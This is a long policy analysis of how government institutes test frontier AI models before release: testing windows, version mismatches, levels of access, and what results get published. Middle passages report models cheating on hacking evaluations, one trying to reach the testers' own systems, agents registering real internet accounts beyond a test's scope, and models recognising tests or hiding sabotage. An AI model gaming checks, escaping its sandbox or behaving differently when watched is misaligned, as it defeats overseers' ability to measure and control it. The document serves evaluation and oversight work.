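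Supporters of legislation answer that American officials can already force models off the market. In June the government used export controls to do this to two models, without publishing a standard or offering a public route of appeal. A statute could require reasons, a deadline and a hearing. This is a good argument for legislation over the present arrangement, but it won't persuade someone who would rather officials didn't have this power at all.

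Immature testing is a more serious difficulty. AISI itself considers the science too young for certification. If a law set a pass mark today, developers would train their models to meet it, and the mark might stay in place long after researchers had found better tests. Customers would also have more reason to treat a pass as proof of safety. But these objections apply only to laws that require a model to pass a test before release. A duty to publish test results, or to admit qualified testers, needs no pass mark and could help researchers improve the tests.

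Opponents also warn that American rules would handicap American companies while Chinese developers carried on. The senators also worry about Chinese competition, but they blame unpredictable decisions more than regulation itself. A law can cover every model sold in a country, wherever its developer is based, as the EU's does. Such a law works poorly for open-weight models, which people can download from abroad. Requiring approval before release might therefore hold back a well-guarded American model while a slightly less capable foreign one circulated freely.

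Sacks would leave safety to the developers, who would lose customers if their products caused harm. That incentive is weakest for the rare disasters that government testers look for, because most of the victims would never have been customers and the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

Even a fair and competent review would delay releases, and each week of delay costs a developer sales and keeps a useful product from the public. Congress could limit the delay by giving testers a fixed period, after which a developer could release the model unless officials gave written reasons to stop it. A short period would satisfy developers but would be of little use if testers needed longer to find the dangers.

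## Whether the time allowed is long enough

Supporters of a short access period say that a few weeks, or even a few days, are enough to catch the most serious dangers, because a model that can break into a bank's network will usually do so in the first round of tests. Critics say that this allows only a surface check, and that attackers will later find what the testers missed. Both can be right, because finding an ability that a model shows readily takes much less time than ruling out one that it shows rarely or only to a skilled user.

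AISI's work on Claude Mythos supports the first view, since the institute published its warning about the model within a week of getting access. But testers need only one convincing demonstration to raise an alarm, while to reassure people they have to show that they searched thoroughly. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the Effective Altruism Forum post about the first version of that model, makes the critics' argument that users have far more time than testers and will also draw out abilities with techniques that nobody had invented at the time of the test.

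The government testers largely agree with the critics on this point. After testing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they could have reached "more robust conclusions" with more time, more resources, and observations of how the model performed after release.

### Known access periods

US AISI and UK AISI did not say how long they had to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1. Their accounts of both tests mention "a limited period of access". OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests but leaves out their contents. OpenAI did give dates for its own outside red teamers, the people it recruits to attack its models, who worked on successive snapshots of o1 from October to early December 2024.

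In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The Financial Times had spoken to eight people inside and outside OpenAI, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4's testers found some worrying abilities only after two months. These reports are now old, and they concern one company's testing rather than a government's, but a danger that took two months to find is direct evidence that a few weeks of testing can be too short.

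In the broadest review, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues concluded that outside evaluators continued to get "days rather than weeks". They read published evaluation reports, existing standards and the research literature, and talked to experts. They did not survey testers or count cases, and they acknowledge that private arrangements may differ from the public record. Their two example models both came from Anthropic, and they note that some recent evaluations had lasted longer. The study therefore shows that very short windows existed, but not how common they were.

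| Model | Testers | Period of access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI staff and outside testers | Six months, according to press reports |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | US and UK institutes | Undisclosed ("limited") |
| o1 (December 2024) | US and UK institutes | Undisclosed ("limited") |
| o1 (December 2024) | OpenAI's outside red teamers | About two months, on changing versions |
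| o3 (April 2025) | OpenAI staff and outside testers | Days, according to press reports |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | AISI | Under a week before it published |
| Claude Fable 5, new safeguards (June 2026) | CAISI | Undisclosed, but at most 18 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AISI | None before release |

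The 18 days cited for Fable 5 run from when the government imposed export controls to when it lifted them. CAISI must have tested the new safeguards within that period, since Anthropic built them in response to the controls.

These periods are not strictly comparable, because a red teamer who tries a few prompts each week for two months may do less than a full-time team does in ten days. The assessors now working inside OpenAI have longer (four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce), but their assignments are broader than testing one model before launch.

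### What takes the time

AISI designs most of its tests before a model arrives, but testers still spend part of the testing window getting them to work. The early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Staff ran practice tasks, read the results, rewrote prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors. They then ran the full set of tests, found remaining faults, and repeated the whole process. Without this work, they might have mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of ability.

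Drawing out a model's full ability takes time. Testers try different prompts, train the model further on chosen examples, and build software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. They use the results of each attempt to plan the next, so they can't do them all at once. Charnock and colleagues think that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new methods or rerun failed tests, and often find only obvious weaknesses. More time also helps evaluators avoid false alarms, which should matter to developers too.

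Expert attacks on safeguards depend even more on people. A specialist may need days to understand how a filter works before finding a way past it. The UK AI Security Institute says its red teamers usually test each scenario only once, because the work takes so much effort.

After the tests are run, people have to read the results. In its cyber test of o1, the American institute gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks, with up to 100 messages per attempt, or up to 40,000 messages in all. It also ran other models for comparison. Experts from the institute, the NSA and CISA reviewed records of the attempts to judge how realistic the tasks were and what the model could do outside the test.

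More computing power speeds up some of this work. Testers can run hundreds of copies of a model at once and have another model grade the answers, if the developer allows enough traffic. It helps much less with a long task in which each step depends on the one before, and it can't shorten a study whose human participants need two weeks to finish. Language models can help write tests and sort through records, but experts still have to check that the tests measure the right thing.

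Deeper access can also save time. If a developer reveals the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, testers can estimate its behaviour from fewer runs. But Charnock and colleagues warn that testers typically need extra time to use deeper access, so a developer can't simply offer it instead of a longer testing period.

At the low end of AISI's 2024 estimates, automated tests take three days, manual work takes one week and the most intensive work takes three weeks. A full investigation that completed these stages one after another would take 31 days, not counting the time the developer needs for repairs. Separate teams could overlap their work, and many models would never need the last stage.

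That saving depends on the quick automated tests, because AISI runs slower ones only after a worrying or surprising result. If the quick tests miss an ability, nobody may look for it again before release. AISI calls it an open question how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones, which is a serious gap in the case for short testing periods.

AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, which would give it more time, but the final version might behave differently. The US government seems to prefer later testing. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. That makes the tests more relevant to the product but leaves less time for them unless the developer delays the launch.

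### How many attempts are enough

Some dangerous failures are rare. A model might refuse a request for help with a weapon 999 times and comply once, because its answers contain an element of chance. If each attempt is independent and fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of finding it in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. With 3,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. A team that stopped at 300 would probably report that it had seen no failures.

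The same reasoning shows how much testers can conclude from a clean result. If they make n attempts and see no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p at which that result would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, p is about 3/n. After 300 attempts with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, and after 3,000, as high as 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, a million attempts by the public would produce about 1,000 failures.

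Whether a short window allows 3,000 attempts depends on who or what makes them. If each takes ten minutes, the total is 500 hours. A hundred copies of a model could finish in five hours, while one expert working by hand would need more than twelve 40-hour weeks.

But real tests are not independent draws, and the o1 results differ greatly from what the formula predicts. The model succeeded in 35% of its attempts at the hacking tasks. If those attempts had been independent, each with a 35% chance of success, ten attempts per task would have solved almost 99% of the tasks. The model solved only 18 of the 40 (45%). It succeeded in roughly four out of five attempts at those 18 tasks and never solved the other 22, so the testers learned less from repeating the same tasks than the number of attempts suggests.

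The same problem affects safeguard tests. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts by sending each of 30 prompts 100 times. If the model's response depends almost entirely on the wording, those attempts amount to only about 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000. That bound also applies only to prompts like the ones the testers chose. An attacker keeps revising prompts that nearly worked rather than picking them at random.

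Skilled testers also strengthen the case for short windows, because a good red teamer may find in an afternoon a weakness that random prompts would not reveal in a month. The formula is a guide to large automated runs and cannot be used to work out how long an expert search should last.

### How the American window went from 90 days to 30

A draft executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump cancelled the signing in May 2026, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness.

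Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said that David Sacks secured the 30-day window and the voluntary framework, while others wanted mandatory testing. Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he could not put off the order indefinitely, and he approved the revised text on the evening of 1 June (*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*). The main change in the text was the shorter window. Axios describes arguments about competitiveness and licensing but gives no estimate of how long the tests would take.

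*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a reasonable argument for the cut. It calls the change probably good, especially for a voluntary scheme, because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 by September. A developer facing a 90-day delay with every model might stop taking part.

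The White House order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, not to the public. If the window were longer, hospitals and utilities, which the order is meant to help, would also have to wait longer to use the model to find their own weaknesses.

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. The American maximum of 30 calendar days contains between 20 and 22 weekdays, so it is about the same as the Code's minimum. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted contain only ten weekdays. The order gives American officials no power to extend the window if they find something alarming on day 29, though a developer could agree to give them longer.

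### What would show that a window is sufficient

Testers could start by recording the day they find each serious weakness. If they find nearly all of the weaknesses in the first ten days of a 30-day window, and search just as hard for the remaining 20, a longer window would probably add little. If they are still finding serious weaknesses on the last day, the window is too short. GPT-4's testers would have seen this pattern if their access had ended just after the two-month discovery.

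They could also keep testing the same version for several months after release and check whether their conclusions change. The American and British institutes planned more extensive tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet after its deployment. Results from only a few models would prove little. If longer testing changed no conclusions for ten models in a row, the true rate of important misses could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as for clean attempts.

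Two teams working separately could estimate how many weaknesses they had both missed, using a method from ecology for counting animals. If AISI found 20 weaknesses and CAISI found 15, with 10 on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30, and the teams would have found 25 of them. With only two on both lists, the estimate would be 150, and the teams would have found 33. The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the easy ones, so the estimate will usually be too low.

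A developer could test more directly whether the window is long enough by hiding known weaknesses in a copy of its model and counting how many the testers find in that time. The result would depend on the testers' skill as well as the time allowed, and the exercise would work only if the planted weaknesses resembled real ones. Testers could run it well before a launch, when nobody is waiting for the result, and publish the share of weaknesses they found after one, two and four weeks without revealing how they found them.

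## Whether testers see the model that is released

A long test is of limited use if the developer then releases something different. An AI product consists of a trained model, filters that screen requests and answers, tools such as web search, and a limit on how much computing power each task can use. The developer can change any of these between the test and the launch, and again after the launch.

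### How the tested and released versions differ

Testers often receive a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the developer has finished training it. A checkpoint can perform worse than the final model. The early version of o1, for example, had trouble using tools. But the difference can also be small. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but had to use the released model for one experiment because the snapshot was unavailable. The two versions gave very similar results on related measures, though this comparison covers only one model and one narrow ability, telling tests from real use.

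Giving testers more time can make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-working-day test that the tested version no longer resembles the released one closely enough. Unless the developer stops changing the model, testers must choose between more time with an older checkpoint and less time with a newer one.

Safeguards can change even later than the model, because a developer can adjust a filter without retraining the model. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on GPT-5.5, and that its outside red teamers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer reported that AISI could not run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". Even if the fix worked, the government testers had examined a different set of safeguards from the one customers got.

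A developer can also release one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos allows more of those tasks and is available only to vetted users. A reader told only that officials had tested "the model" would not know which safeguards were in place during the test.

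Tools and computing budgets affect the results too. AISI found in 2026 that an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, solves harder tasks when testers let it use more computing. A customer who uses more computing than the testers did may therefore see abilities the testers missed. Testers can also give a model more freedom than its developer does. In July, AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol live internet access and turned off the filters that block hacking requests. OpenAI (2026) pointed out that these settings did not reflect ordinary use.

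An update after launch can make an earlier test out of date. Anthropic replaced the classifier on Claude Fable 5 within three weeks of the model's release, so any test of the original safeguards no longer applied to the product. Customers can also change a model if the developer lets them. Bowen and colleagues noted in early 2025 that Google allowed customers to fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made its safeguards easy to remove. Google's published tests for dangerous abilities covered only the version with safeguards.

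Testers can catch some late changes by repeating part of their work on the launch version. This is practical for automated tests, but not for a long search by experts. The developer could also give testers a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, like the software fingerprint in OpenMined's secure-enclave trial. A matching fingerprint would show that the weights had not changed, but the filters around them still could have. Testers would also need a way to confirm that customers were using those weights.

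### Why testers need two versions

Testing a version with reduced safeguards shows what a model can do, while testing the release version shows how well the developer prevents people from using those abilities. Suppose the release version completes 2 of 100 hacking tasks. If the reduced-safeguard version completes 3, the model is bad at hacking, and someone who defeats the safeguards gains little. If it completes 60, the model is a capable hacking tool, and only the safeguards keep attackers from using it. Testers who had only the release version couldn't distinguish these cases, because they would record a score of 2 in both.

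Testers who had only the reduced-safeguard version, by contrast, would know that the model could complete 60 tasks, but not whether an ordinary user could get it to attempt one. Bowen and colleagues describe four possible combinations of results, each with different consequences for release.

| | Release version reliably refuses | Release version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Low risk, even if someone gets past the safeguards | Little danger now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
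| **Dangerous ability found** | Possibly acceptable as a monitored online service, but not as open weights | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

"Reduced" safeguards can mean different things. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version to test whether its Claude 3 and 3.5 models could help with weapons, but Bowen and colleagues complained that the company did not say how often that version still refused. Meta reported hacking tests of Llama 3.1 "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions, testers can judge its knowledge from only the other 70, and they will underestimate that knowledge if they score the refusals as failures.

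When Bowen and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025, outside testers, including government ones, mostly had access only to the safeguarded version. AISI has had deeper access since, including in its July test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also showed why developers hesitate to grant it. AISI had told the agents to break into a set of simulated networks but had not specified how they could use the open internet. On 28 July, three days after the test began, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with real internet services. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

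OpenAI responded by promising to review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 was also involved, paused some external hacking tests, according to Ticong. These precautions are reasonable, since a model with its safeguards off can do serious damage if it gets out of a test. But they also mean testers can lose access to the version they most need because of a mistake in their own laboratory.

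### What each degree of access can show

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three broad levels. With black-box access, testers can send the model requests and read its responses, sometimes including its reasoning, and may get a version with weaker safeguards. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's inner workings and fine-tune it. White-box access gives them full access to the model, including its internal activity and the training signals that shape it.

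| What testers get | What it lets them conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Whether particular requests produce dangerous help | Whether other requests would, and what the safeguards are hiding |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a poor answer came from refusal, confusion or lack of ability | Whether the written reasoning leaves out something important |
| A reduced-safeguard version | Roughly what a successful attacker could get from the model | Whether better prompts or tools would bring out more |
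| Fine-tuning and word probabilities | A firmer estimate of the most the model can do, and how often it fails | Whether the model has a hidden aim that no test has triggered |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether there are signs of abilities or deception that the answers don't reveal | How to interpret those signs, because the methods are still developing |

Charnock and colleagues consider black-box access enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. They recommend grey-box access when a model is much more capable than its predecessor, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the test. By that standard, government testers should often have more than black-box access, because they concentrate on the most capable new models.

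The meaning of a test result can depend on whether the developer lets testers read the model's reasoning. In the study by Souly and colleagues, AISI could read the full reasoning of three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, while the Anthropic models sometimes did. The possibility may have come up less often in GPT-5's reasoning, or just as often but where AISI could not see it. With full access to that reasoning, AISI might have been able to tell which.

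Access to a model's internal activity could help testers detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which researchers trained simple detectors, called linear probes, on that activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Independent testers don't normally get this access.

Even so, a 1% error rate matters when deception is rare. If a model gave 100,000 answers and 100 of them were deceptive, a probe that caught 97 would also flag about 999 honest answers. Only about one alert in eleven would be correct. The probe would still be useful, because people would have to read about 1,100 answers instead of 100,000.

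Giving testers deeper access carries risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and that a dishonest tester could misuse a version without safeguards. Developers can limit these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and having testers use a controlled connection.

### Cheating and recognising a test

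Even with the right version and deep access, testers may misread a model's behaviour. The model can appear more capable than it is if it cheats on a test, or safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task forbids or that lies outside its scope, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. In AISI's hacking tests, some models searched the internet for the answer or attacked the computer running the test. All five models AISI examined cheated in some runs. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each model 475 times, and attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

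In one case, AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept looking for workarounds and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking the models what they had done did not reliably reveal cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore has people read the records before it publishes a capability score, and says that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Based on the five models' rates, about 260 of the 2,375 runs involved attempted cheating. Reviewers have to find those runs and decide whether each score is genuine. AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time for this work.

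It is harder to deal with models recognizing that they are being tested, because the results can show no sign of a problem. Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used them as research assistants. They built a simulated workplace in which a second model played the user and supplied the results of the first model's actions. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four.

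The researchers then checked whether the models could tell the simulation from real work, using records of AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as the real examples. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model picked out the simulated record only 62% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The models identified the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. Testers can make the simulated software more realistic, but a request to weaken another model's safety training would still be suspicious.

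Models sometimes said, without being prompted, that they might be in a test. The Opus 4.5 snapshot did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. Mentioning a test does not prove that a model changed its behaviour, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. The researchers acknowledge that their tests would probably miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

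O'Brien is more pessimistic, writing in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use "with high reliability". AISI's results suggest that this depends on the task. It may also depend on how much a model can discover about its surroundings. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name and inferred a staff member's identity.

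OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable, partly because the model can recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers looking for deception now need to see inside a model. Apollo sells testing and would benefit from more access, but Seth and Sankarapu's point about hidden aims supports its argument.

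Running the same test more times does not show how a model behaves in real use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Even 3,000 attempts without a failure show that the failure rate in real use is low only if the model behaves the same way there as in tests. A short test can still prove that a model has a dangerous ability, as long as someone checks that the model did not cheat.

### The dispute over AISI's access in 2026

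In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test new models before release, although all three had joined the Bletchley testing statement. By October 2024, AISI had carried out several pre-release tests.

The 2026 dispute began with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic submitted the model only to American vetting organisations and had never bypassed AISI before. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1. When journalists asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

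On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered the models released on 22 September, but neither company confirmed that it did.

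A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That policy is consistent with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra only if American officials had finished with the model first. It also does not explain why AISI was able to test Mythos 5, which was also available only to selected American organisations. Ticong raised this question and found no answer. Anthropic may have been following the White House's request before the press learned of it, or the July incident may have made the company more cautious. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed either explanation.

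The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. According to The Straits Times, American developers could again give AISI early access without conflict with the administration. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep testing models before release. He was "very confident" of access to the latest ones, but would not promise that it would last. He told Bloomberg that countries relying on someone else's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

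*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two press reports. The reversal came 40 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement.

It is unclear what AISI has received since the reversal. By late November, it had not named on its blog any new model it had tested before release since then. But AISI publishes only selected results, so developers may still have sent it models.

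### How far others can narrow the review

A developer can narrow a voluntary review without refusing it. It can send an early checkpoint, hide the model's reasoning or decline to provide a version with reduced safeguards, and AISI can still say that it tested the model. Outsiders learned about the Mythos 5.1 case because the model was missing from AISI's tests altogether. They would have been much less likely to notice if Anthropic had supplied a version that let AISI investigate only some of its questions.

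Testing after release is a partial remedy. AISI can use a public model as any customer can, though usually with the model's safeguards on. It could have studied Fable 5.1 this way and learned how well the public safeguards worked. But it could not have bought access to Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer restrictions in cybersecurity and biology, because Anthropic offered that version only to American organisations.

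The US government also showed that it could narrow another country's review with a request, without a new law. Developers had reason to comply, because in June the same administration had forced Anthropic's models off the market. The reversal suggests that this power has limits, but another country's testing body might have had less success than AISI. Britain could lobby as a close ally, and developers benefit from AISI's work because it finds weaknesses they can fix.

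American testers examined Mythos 5.1, but a second team with its own methods did not. Letting the Americans go first would be a modest restriction if their tests took a few days, but if the tests took most of the time before launch, AISI would be testing models that customers already had. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did with o1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also do work that does not depend on early access to models. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, but it would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling there.

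## What the public is told about the results

The public learns nothing from a test unless someone publishes the findings. AISI and CAISI have moved in opposite directions on publishing them. AISI left model names out of its first results but now often includes them. CAISI, the American institute, helped write two detailed reports on named American models in late 2024, but its known reports since then have all been about Chinese models.

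### AISI's results, from colours to names

AISI published its first results in May 2024, on five language models that people were already using. It called the models red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers didn't know the models' names or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. If AISI had found a weakness in the blue model, a company using that model could not have known it was affected. The results were more useful to other researchers, who could see what kinds of tests AISI was running.

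The joint reports that AISI and its American counterpart published in late 2024 were much more open. They named the models tested, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The o1 report also gave enough detail about the hacking tests for outsiders to analyse the results themselves. The most important omission was how long the testers had access.

A year later, AISI went back to anonymous results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 systems. AISI wanted to show general trends rather than "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The report's charts typically follow the best score that any model reached by a given date. Readers can see how fast the most capable models are improving, but not which developer built them.

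AISI reported that by 2025, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The success rate in tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI also found that people without scientific training were much more likely to write a workable plan for a virus experiment with a leading model than with only the internet. It withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks and warned that its tests might underestimate what models can do.

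These results help a minister decide how urgently to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, but they are much less useful to someone choosing a product. For example, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. AISI did not say which model was which, so a hospital choosing between them could not tell from this finding which was harder to jailbreak.

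Even when models aren't named, a finding is more useful to customers if it applies to every model tested. AISI reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so anyone using one of those systems knows it had at least one vulnerability. AISI could publish this without singling out a developer.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began naming models much more often. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called that model a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement in multi-step attacks. A later AISI post gave results for both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and mentioned that AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview since its pre-release test. Without that detail, readers might have assumed that the two posts' results for Mythos Preview described the same version.

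AISI also named the five models in its study of cheating. But AISI chooses which results to publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reports that name models are typical of its work.

### CAISI's 40 evaluations and eight reports

When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, it said CAISI had "completed" more than 40 evaluations. Some later accounts wrongly gave this as the number published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for instance, says the agency had already published more than 40 evaluations, which "served as a shared public baseline".

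By the day of the announcement, the American institute had published only five known reports on particular models. Two were the joint reports with AISI in 2024. The other three covered models from Chinese developers: several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

Five reports from more than 40 evaluations is less than one in eight. The comparison is rough, because NIST did not define what it counted as an evaluation, and one report can cover several models. The count may also miss some reports, since NIST's list of CAISI news leaves out the one on Kimi K2 Thinking. But dozens of reports would have to be missing for The Standing's figure to be right.

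CAISI has since published assessments of three more Chinese models: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the developer Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it tested jointly with AISI. That makes eight known reports, six of them on Chinese models. The two on American models date from 2024, before the institute became CAISI.

One reason for the emphasis on Chinese models is the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, directs CAISI to publish evaluations of them. Another is probably that most of these models have open weights, so CAISI can test them without the developer's help or a promise of confidentiality. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI itself ran the model on cloud computers, and NIST described the processors and settings in detail.

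CAISI publishes the most about the models that are easiest for outsiders to test. Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and check CAISI's work, but outsiders can't do this with an unreleased American model. Such a model may well be more dangerous, since CAISI estimated in May 2026 that leading Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones.

The reports on Chinese models include some information about American models, which CAISI uses for comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, while Anthropic's Opus 4 solved 46.9% and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40%. On CVE-Bench, another set of hacking tasks, the two American models were nearly level, with Opus 4 solving 66.7% and GPT-5 solving 65.6%.

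*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" completed 28.5. AISI and CAISI withheld the names of those models and their separate averages. If there were two, they might have averaged 28 and 29, or one might have completed all 32 steps every time while the other averaged 25.

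AISI and CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards disabled. Their report doesn't name these models or explain why, though the developers may have supplied them on condition that the names be left out. The report does include the main comparison officials wanted to make, that Kimi K3 was well behind the American models.

Some results from work with the American centre now reach the public through a company. In October 2026, Scale AI, which builds AI tests for businesses and governments, released 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and FedScoop reports that they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about two-thirds. The models usually gave an answer even when they identified that it might help someone do harm.

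Scale keeps the questions private, but the public can still learn something from the results about a risk that the government chose to examine. The findings come from a company and are not an official judgement. Scale also hopes to build more tests for the government, so it benefits if officials think they need more.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

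According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's reporting, the instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to remove dangerous details from reports, but a weak reason to stop all of them, because attackers could already download and try the models CAISI had been writing about.

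The Journal's sources also described a struggle over who should test AI models. Some officials thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If so, the pause may have been partly about who spoke for the government on AI risk. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies that build AI tests. He also valued CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, which he said helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

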